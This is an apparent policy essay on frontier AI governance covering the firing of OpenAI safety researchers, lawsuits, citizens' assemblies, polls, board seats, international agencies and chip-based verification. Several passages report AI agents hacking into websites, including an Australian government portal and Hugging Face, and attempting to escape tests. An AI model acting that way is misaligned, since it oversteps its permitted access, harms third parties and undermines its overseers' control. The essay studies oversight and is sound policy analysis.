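In early October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the alleged misconduct included passing material to an outside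 AI safety organisation.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices. Korbak reported being told, only verbally, that the problem was how Korbak and METR had communicated, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's belief that the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

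Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the three safety researchers it fired are right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else. Still, thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* observes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. In 2024 a departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

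SB 53 might not have helped much even if the researchers' account is correct. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI, so the law does not protect what an employee tells it. The law could cover Korbak's internal warnings if they concerned a specific and substantial danger, but it might not cover a general worry about monitoring. This lack of protection for disclosures to outside evaluators will matter more as companies bring them in, because their work depends on employees talking freely. Legislators could make approved evaluators lawful recipients of safety reports, and companies could give staff a written list of what they may not share.

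### Advocacy groups in Congress and in court

On September 16, 2026, a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They said that the most advanced AI systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and made three demands:

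- the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards
- independent evaluations should be compulsory
- federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further

The SAFE AI Act draft that followed meets all three. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the third and much of the second, but not the first. The letter may have helped, though the summer's incidents and the November election would have pushed legislators the same way.

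Some of the same groups then went to court. On November 12, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The groups argue that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by endangering the public and breaking into other people's computers. They add that California law does not let a developer defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

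A court will first ask whether the groups have standing, the right to bring the case. Under the unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023 because the association had spent staff time on the problem itself, not only on suing. The US Supreme Court was much less receptive to such claims in a 2024 case about an abortion drug, which may be one reason the groups chose a state court.

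Even if the plaintiffs have standing, the remedy is a harder problem. The judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, which AI companies themselves dispute. The judge would also be setting national policy after hearing from four nonprofits and five companies, but not from patients who might benefit from a better model. But judges grant injunctions when money could not repair the harm, and the complaint cites strong evidence on that point. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

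State attorneys general can sue more easily, since they can generally enforce consumer protection law without having suffered a loss themselves. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight more states sought orders to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. But attorneys general choose their own cases and may not be interested in a danger that worries an advocacy group.

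Congress could give advocacy groups a more reliable role by letting them sue an AI regulator that fails to perform a duty required by law, such as issuing safety rules by a deadline. The Clean Air Act already lets citizens sue the environmental regulator for this kind of failure. Plaintiffs in federal court would still need to show an injury of their own.

Advocacy groups would also need money. In California, the utilities regulator can order a power company to pay a consumer group's costs if the group made a substantial contribution to a decision. An AI regulator could fund groups by charging very large developers 0.1% of their spending on AI. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion test would pay more than $3 million a year, enough for a small team of lawyers and engineers. The regulator should distribute the money, because a group that depends on a company for its grant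 will find it hard to sue that company.

The third requirement is access to evidence. A group can't object to a waived test if it never learns of the waiver. Once a lawsuit gets past the early motions, plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents, and the judge can forbid them to share the sensitive ones. Under tripartism, a few groups with security clearances could see such documents without suing.

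### How a citizens' assembly works

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery spend time learning about a subject and then make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses; 734 people answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend for four days. Graduates made up 49% of these volunteers, so a simple lottery would have selected too many of them. The organisers therefore gave volunteers different chances of selection. For example, to seat 15 graduates among 40 members, they could give each of the 87 graduates a 17% chance (15/87) and each of the 90 others a 28% chance (25/90). The real draw also balanced age, sex and political views, and the final group was 37.5% graduates.

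During the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two national politicians, and chose issues. During the second, they drafted, debated and voted on proposals. They approved 20, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They left with a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived.

In a survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly asks in its preamble for limits on AI's autonomous decision-making, but none of its 20 proposals deals specifically with loss of control. The opening lecture covered AI's history, how it works, its energy needs and Swiss projects. Perhaps members cared more about jobs and copyright, but people can deliberate well only on subjects that someone has explained to them. An assembly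 on existential risk would need a briefing checked by both worried and sceptical experts.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a related method, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a larger sample, let the participants study and discuss the subject, and then survey them again. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which concerned a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms, also used control groups of people who did not deliberate. Comparing participants with the control groups helps show whether people changed their minds because of the discussions or the news.

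Other assemblies have dealt with AI in narrower settings. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) reports on an assembly her research team ran online. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* covers an EU panel that discussed AI among other subjects.

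| | Who took part | Main result | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US assembly on high-risk AI (published 2024) | 40 US residents, eight days online | Most wanted agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable for harm | A research project, with no government bound to reply |
| Swiss assembly (2025) | 40 residents, four days | 20 proposals | The organisers offer them as a basis for debate |
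| Forum on AI agents (2025) | 503 people in the US and India | Agents could do riskier tasks if users approve the final action | Advice to the companies that took part, including Meta and Microsoft |
| Snohomish County (2026) | 40 residents, three weekends | 35 recommendations on the county's own use of AI | The county received the report in July |
| EU panel (2026) | About 150 people from all 27 member states | 23 recommendations on democracy | The Commission says they will inform its work |

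None of the five addressed how much extinction risk is acceptable or whether governments should license frontier models. They show that ordinary people can work through trade-offs about AI and produce usable proposals, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that they could do the same for existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did address existential risk, with surveys before and after a book talk at Harvard. But the audience had chosen to attend, so its views can't be taken as the public's.

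### What opinion polls add

An assembly of 40 people is too small to measure national opinion. If 60% of its members back a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, even if the members are a perfectly random sample. Polls measure national opinion better, although most respondents have thought about the question for only a few seconds.

AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* reports the 2025 figures below, which come from a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for slower AI development. The 2026 figures come from Hendrix, Wiblin and Crowell & Moring.

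| Year | View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Development should be slow and heavily regulated | 73% |
| 2025 | Advanced AI development should pause until proven safe | 64% |
| 2025 | Development should be fast and unregulated | 5% |
| 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| 2026 | The government should keep safety rules even if they slow development | About 80% |
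| 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 67% |
| 2026 | AI is advancing too slowly | 2% |
| 2026 | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% of voters |

The questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed between the two years. But large majorities wanted more caution in both years, including the 53% of Republicans who thought in 2026 that the government had done too little. The exit poll is weaker evidence about safety because it combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills.

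Polls are much less informative about which institution should act. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. A legislator could reasonably conclude from these polls that the public wants stricter rules, but not that it prefers licensing to private verification, which few respondents will have heard of.

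### Seats on the board

Under a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026, each AI company would need a federal charter and would have to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with the rules, and the company would need a new charter every ten years. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill.

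Unlike advocacy groups, the three directors would regularly see internal papers before a decision. But on a board of nine, they could still lose every vote six to three. The framework would work better if any one of them could report a concern directly to the regulator. Who chose the public-interest director would also matter, because a company would probably pick someone agreeable.

Worker representation has a mixed record as a safety check. Employees' representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests, and measurements by outside researchers exposed the cheating. AI workers may also side with management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer. A union director elected by those employees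 would hardly have opposed him. The safety specialist and the public-interest director are more likely to disagree with management, provided their pay doesn't depend on the share price.

### Are these voices competent, effective and representative?

Lay people lack the expertise to answer many questions about regulating frontier AI, as critics of public participation say. An assembly should not decide, for example, whether four attempted escapes in 100 simulations indicate a real danger. Nearly all of Zhang's participants said after eight days that they could tell someone what AI is and does, but this is a modest achievement, and they assessed it themselves. The acceptable level of risk, however, is largely a value judgement. To make it, members need to understand what a one in 10,000 chance of extinction means and what would be lost through a delay, but not how to train a model.

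Citizens' assemblies are also too slow to convene in the week before a model's release. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) sensibly proposes that an assembly set the bounds of emergency action in advance and that officials act within them. The assembly could decide, for example, how strong the evidence must be before the government shuts down a model that hospitals rely on.

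Critics are often right that assemblies only give the appearance of public influence, as the last column of the table of assemblies suggests, but some assemblies do change policy. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law. The government then held a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without a filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. Governments can make this less likely by committing beforehand to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date.

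*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the public more than an advisory role. A council of 100 randomly chosen people would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would select three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts for their models. This would give the public real leverage without letting it draft technical rules. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because a model can depart from its constitution and the contracts do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

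Organised groups are unrepresentative. Nobody elected the 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate, and some of them exist to campaign on AI risk. Assemblies are also unrepresentative, though less so. In Switzerland only about 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and a weighted lottery can correct for differences in education but not in willingness to give up two weekends. Being unrepresentative matters less for advocacy groups than it seems, as long as their job is to supply evidence and arguments that officials must answer rather than to vote. They should disclose who funds them, as should the companies' trade associations.

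Security is a good reason to withhold some information, such as weapon designs and weaknesses in a company's defences, but not to exclude the public from the whole subject. An assembly can debate how much risk is tolerable without seeing such details. When a dispute depends on secret evidence, Britain's courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearances who argue for a person barred from seeing it. The advocates generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, so the arrangement is imperfect, but it is much better than letting the government's account go unchallenged. American intelligence staff can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to congressional committees, and AI employees could have a similar channel.

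### People who cannot take part

An American regulator's decisions would affect billions of people who can't vote in the United States. Neither the plaintiffs in San Francisco nor a randomly chosen council of Americans represents them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would have a better claim than any national body to speak for people abroad, but because of its independence, no one would be obliged to follow its advice. In the meantime, a national regulator could invite foreign participants to its own assemblies. The forum on AI agents has already asked the same questions of samples of people from India and the United States.

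Future generations can't attend, so someone has to speak for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, whose recommendations public bodies must answer but can reject. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some groups of residents to deliberate as if they were living in 2060, and those groups favoured longer-term plans than groups speaking for themselves. An assembly on AI could give several members that role and make them responsible for raising the risk of extinction. They would have to guess what future people want, but it is fairly safe to assume that future people would want humanity to survive.

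## Which tasks need an international body?

A national regulator has little control over a model that a company builds abroad, even if the model does harm in the regulator's own country. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australian officials could not have prevented this by regulating Australian companies.

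AI development can also move to another country. Researchers may be slow to emigrate, but a company can rent chips abroad fairly quickly. A government could attract this business by promising not to regulate it, much as tax havens attract money. Belfield (2024) calls such a country a "compute haven" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Even a government that wants strict rules may fear that restraint will let a rival get ahead. It gains from holding back only if the rival will probably do the same. International inspectors could make restraint less risky by detecting cheating quickly.

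A government can test models and license releases at home on its own, but it needs to work with other governments to agree on the evidence, warn of accidents that cross borders, and check that everyone keeps to a shared limit.

### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutional models. Each could be a new organisation or a new role for an existing one.

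| Model | Task | Precedents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Thin research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow standards, and countries that stay out |
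| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | May spread dangerous systems |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research jointly | The physics laboratory CERN | Companies may refuse access to their models |

For one recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the dangers of advanced AI was far thinner when Ho and colleagues wrote, and thin research makes a commission's conclusions easier for politicians to dispute. Broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but agreement harder. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

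A governance organisation could monitor compliance more or less intrusively. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could check whether each country has adequate laws, as ICAO does for air safety, or it could inspect data centres itself. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could persuade other countries to join by restricting AI imports from those without certification, much as they keep out flights from places without ICAO certification. This would pressure companies that sell abroad, but not a secret military project or a laboratory that uses its models only internally.

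A body that shares access to AI models could make countries more willing to accept rules, because they would get something in return. But countries can divert shared technology from its intended use. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Access to a model also does little for a country that lacks trained engineers or reliable electricity.

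A joint research project would need access to models that companies guard closely. But researchers can develop many tests without seeing a model's weights, and can study the inner workings of older models, which are less sensitive. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose products they are trying to make safe. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to limit that loss.

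### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield's proposal, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, links four institutions through the scarce advanced chips that companies need to train frontier models.

| Institution | Phases |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Risk assessments before large training runs; stronger security; usage reports and data-centre audits; official approval before release |
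| International AI Agency | National institutes test models; they share methods and data; governments agree on standards at summits; the agency monitors compliance; it tries out data-centre inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of advanced chips; a record of each owner, with random audits; security features built into chips; no large sales to countries outside the scheme |
| US-led allied partnership | Agreement on a pilot project; the pilot; gradual growth; absorption of remaining projects; agreements with adversaries |

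The agency and the chip agreement would support each other, as the IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do. The treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's scheme, members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that meet the AI agency's standards.

Inspectors would start by reviewing documents. They could check whether a company had published the safety policies it promised and whether its security claims matched what national institutes found.

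Later they could monitor chips remotely. An auditor would send a randomly chosen chip a mathematical challenge that the chip can answer in time only if it is idle. A late answer would suggest that the chip may be part of a training run the company has not reported. The auditor would learn that the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Response times can also show where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. An answer from Beijing, about 7,800 kilometres away, would take at least 52 milliseconds. Belfield greatly understates how easy it would be to notice a chip diverted from Europe to China, because he puts the extra delay at a few microseconds.

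Random audits would catch large thefts without checking every chip. Suppose the registry lists 10 million chips and smugglers have diverted 100,000 of them. Inspectors who try to find 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). If the smugglers had taken only 1,000, the chance would be about 3%, but 1,000 chips are too few to train a frontier model today.

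On-site inspectors could open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring features. Future chips could also block large training runs until several parties had approved them cryptographically, which would give each party a veto.

In the allied partnership, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield ranks this above a private or a purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Belfield also ranks it as the least adversarial option, which seems optimistic, since Chinese officials would probably think a Western alliance that pooled its chips and money was racing. The alliance has also weakened, and after the US request to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute, it is hard to imagine the two countries sharing a frontier model.

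The threat to withhold chips works best on countries that have no alternative supply, such as the Gulf states, which import large numbers of chips. China, by contrast, is developing its own. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Huawei showed a system linking many of its chips into one large computer at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has reported that its exclusion from the Chinese market helped competitors build larger networks of customers and developers. The longer the export controls last, the less China has to gain from a deal that would lift them.

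### The nuclear comparison

The IAEA's inspectors work much like accountants. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, they expect to find 550. If they measure only 541, then 9 kilograms are missing, and the agency treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb.

Chips are in some respects easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units and can carry serial numbers. Some of the plutonium in a large processing plant is in liquids and pipes, where small measurement errors add up to many kilograms. Chip production also depends on fewer companies. Belfield notes that many steps in producing advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

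| | Nuclear material | Chips | Data centres | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms | Registered chips | Buildings, electricity use and the chips inside | Only the copies a developer shows them |
| What they might miss | A secret plant | Smuggled chips, or who rents the legal ones | What the chips are computing | A stolen or hidden copy |

The comparison with plutonium no longer holds once a model exists. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so checking the stock would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could monitor how a model is made far more effectively than how it spreads, so they would have to act before or during training.

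The amount of computing inspectors need to watch for also keeps shrinking, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. If one chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If the price of a chip stayed the same, the same result would take about 3,200 of the latest chips after two years and 320 after four. Inspectors could find 32,000 chips, but 320 could fit in an ordinary office building.

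Chip inspections could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it permanently. The delay is still valuable because the first model capable of escaping human control will probably come from one of the largest computing clusters, so governments would have some time to prepare before smaller groups could build one too. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme becomes much less attractive if developers stop depending on huge, concentrated training runs.

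One objection to the comparison is that the IAEA failed. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Belfield replies that most assessments judge the agency remarkably successful, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined it. That defence is reasonable, but the agency took a long time to become effective. It opened in 1957 and had no model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s.

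A more serious difficulty is who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept them voluntarily. Those two countries have the leading AI developers, so they most need inspecting. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer parallel. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for decades, and agreements in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. Yet from 1988 each side stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's territory. Rivals can accept intrusive checks when both fear the alternative, though these two took a long time to do so.

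### What exists in December 2026

Existing international bodies assess evidence, compare methods or host discussions, but none can inspect a frontier developer or stop a model.

| Body | Members and selection | Powers | Role of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts; the General Assembly appoints them for three years | Publishes assessments | No seats; members serve as individuals |
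| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discussion | Can contribute to discussions |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent writers; more than 30 countries nominate reviewers | Publishes assessments | Can review drafts, without a vote |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU agreed to form it in 2024, and Kenya was a member at its launch | Shares methods and runs joint tests | No votes; companies supply models to individual institutes |
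| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Exchange of views and warnings | None announced |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Promotes cooperation | None announced |

The UN panel comes closest to the commission that Ho and colleagues described. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the General Assembly appointed the members, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on July 1, whereas an IPCC assessment takes years. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, warns in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable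 AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The panel's funding is less certain. At a United Nations press conference, a journalist pointed out that the organisation was close to running out of money and that member states had asked for the panel's secretariat to work within existing resources. Secretary-General António Guterres was confident that the panel would get funding. A panel that relies on borrowed staff and on members with other jobs will struggle to keep up with a technology that changes every month.

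Consensus has also affected what the panel says. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. This omission matters because governments often copy UN definitions, and regulators have to impose duties on somebody. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels lose authority if they don't balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

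The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and it meets next in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a separate series of AI summits. The two assessments are therefore unlikely to disagree sharply, but governments should not treat their agreement as fully independent confirmation.

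Belfield hoped that the network of safety institutes would grow into the international agency. If its members agreed on the best way to test for a danger and used that method at home, they would create an international standard without a treaty. This is still the most practical route to common tests. But the institutes can share only what their governments and the companies allow, and the American request to withhold models from Britain shows how quickly one member can lose access.

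### The US-China channel

In May 2026, on the sidelines of a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

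If agents from an American company escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and have to decide whether it was an attack. A message through the channel could calm them, but only if American officials knew about the escape. OpenAI took eight days to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. The message would also have to be credible, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too. Sharing the agents' activity logs would help, but companies would have to keep the logs and hand them over quickly.

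Neither government's statement defines an incident or names the officials who would answer a call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that in both countries, the people who know how to test models often lack authority, and those in charge lack that expertise. A channel between two foreign ministries might be useless in the first hours of an incident unless technical staff could use it too.

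The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". These principles are useful, but neither government has explained how the other could check that it follows them.

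Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The dispute also points to a gap in chip registries. A chip can sit legally in Malaysia while a customer in another country rents it, so inspectors would need to know both where it is and who is using it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. An incident channel requires much less of both sides, because neither has to slow down or reveal how its models work.

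### China's proposals

The Chinese government presents AI governance as a matter of development as well as safety. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, a "people-centered approach" and "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit".

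Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. In the same speech, according to InfoCom, he compared AI development to a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo. He wanted AI to stay under human control but opposed stretching the idea of national security or putting one country's security above that of others, a clear reference to American chip controls. He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places, to be provided over five years according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

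WAICO thus resembles the body for spreading access more than an inspectorate, and its stated aims do not include checking anyone's models. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya among the members. Kenya is the only one of the 29 that was also an initial member of the network of safety institutes. China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. But Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, so the UN's leadership evidently does not see it simply as a rival.

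A more technical set of proposals comes from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose report involved experts from Chinese and foreign institutions, including companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They would coordinate five things across borders:

- safety evaluations, so that results from different countries are comparable
- verification that developers keep their safety commitments
- incident reporting and joint response
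- oversight of agents and of models with published weights
- help for countries that lack the tools and skills

They would divide responsibilities according to who controls a model or its uses, giving companies and research institutions a defined role alongside governments. They also want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and to keep the ability to shut systems down. American safety bills contain much the same measures. The two countries' experts therefore seem to agree more about what to test than their governments do about who should have the chips.

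### How many countries should take part?

Scientific assessment and shared access work best in bodies with many members. A scientific panel can rely largely on published research, so it has few secrets to protect. Governments are also more likely to believe a report that scientists from their own region helped write.

For inspections, it matters more which countries join than how many. Belfield expects an agency of US allies without China, because of US-Chinese hostility, the chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could start sooner and agree on standards more easily. But American officials are reluctant to slow down AI development mainly because of China, and inspections that left China out would not reassure them. WAICO, by contrast, includes China but not the United States.

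Governments also share secrets more readily in small groups. Two might exchange details of a near miss that neither would give to all 193 UN members. Companies have secrets too, and in the 1990s American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. Checking response times and a few random chips would reveal very little about a company's methods, but also very little about whether a cluster was serving customers or training a dangerous model, so enforcing a limit on AI research would require usage records as well.

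No arrangement could easily punish the most powerful members. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. In a bilateral agreement, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying. That threat could be enough to deter cheating if inspectors detected it within weeks, before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

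An agreement between two governments would still leave everyone else exposed to risks they had not agreed to. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Critics make a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows some countries but not others to have nuclear weapons. Ho and colleagues add that small groups of countries decide faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. The United States and China could reduce these problems by negotiating the inspections between themselves, publishing the main results for all UN members, and setting out from the start how other countries could join.

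A registry of advanced chips could begin before any of this. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would not need China's consent, and inspectors could use it later under almost any agreement. Delay would make it less useful, because chips sold before it opens would be harder to trace and training a dangerous model would take fewer chips each year.
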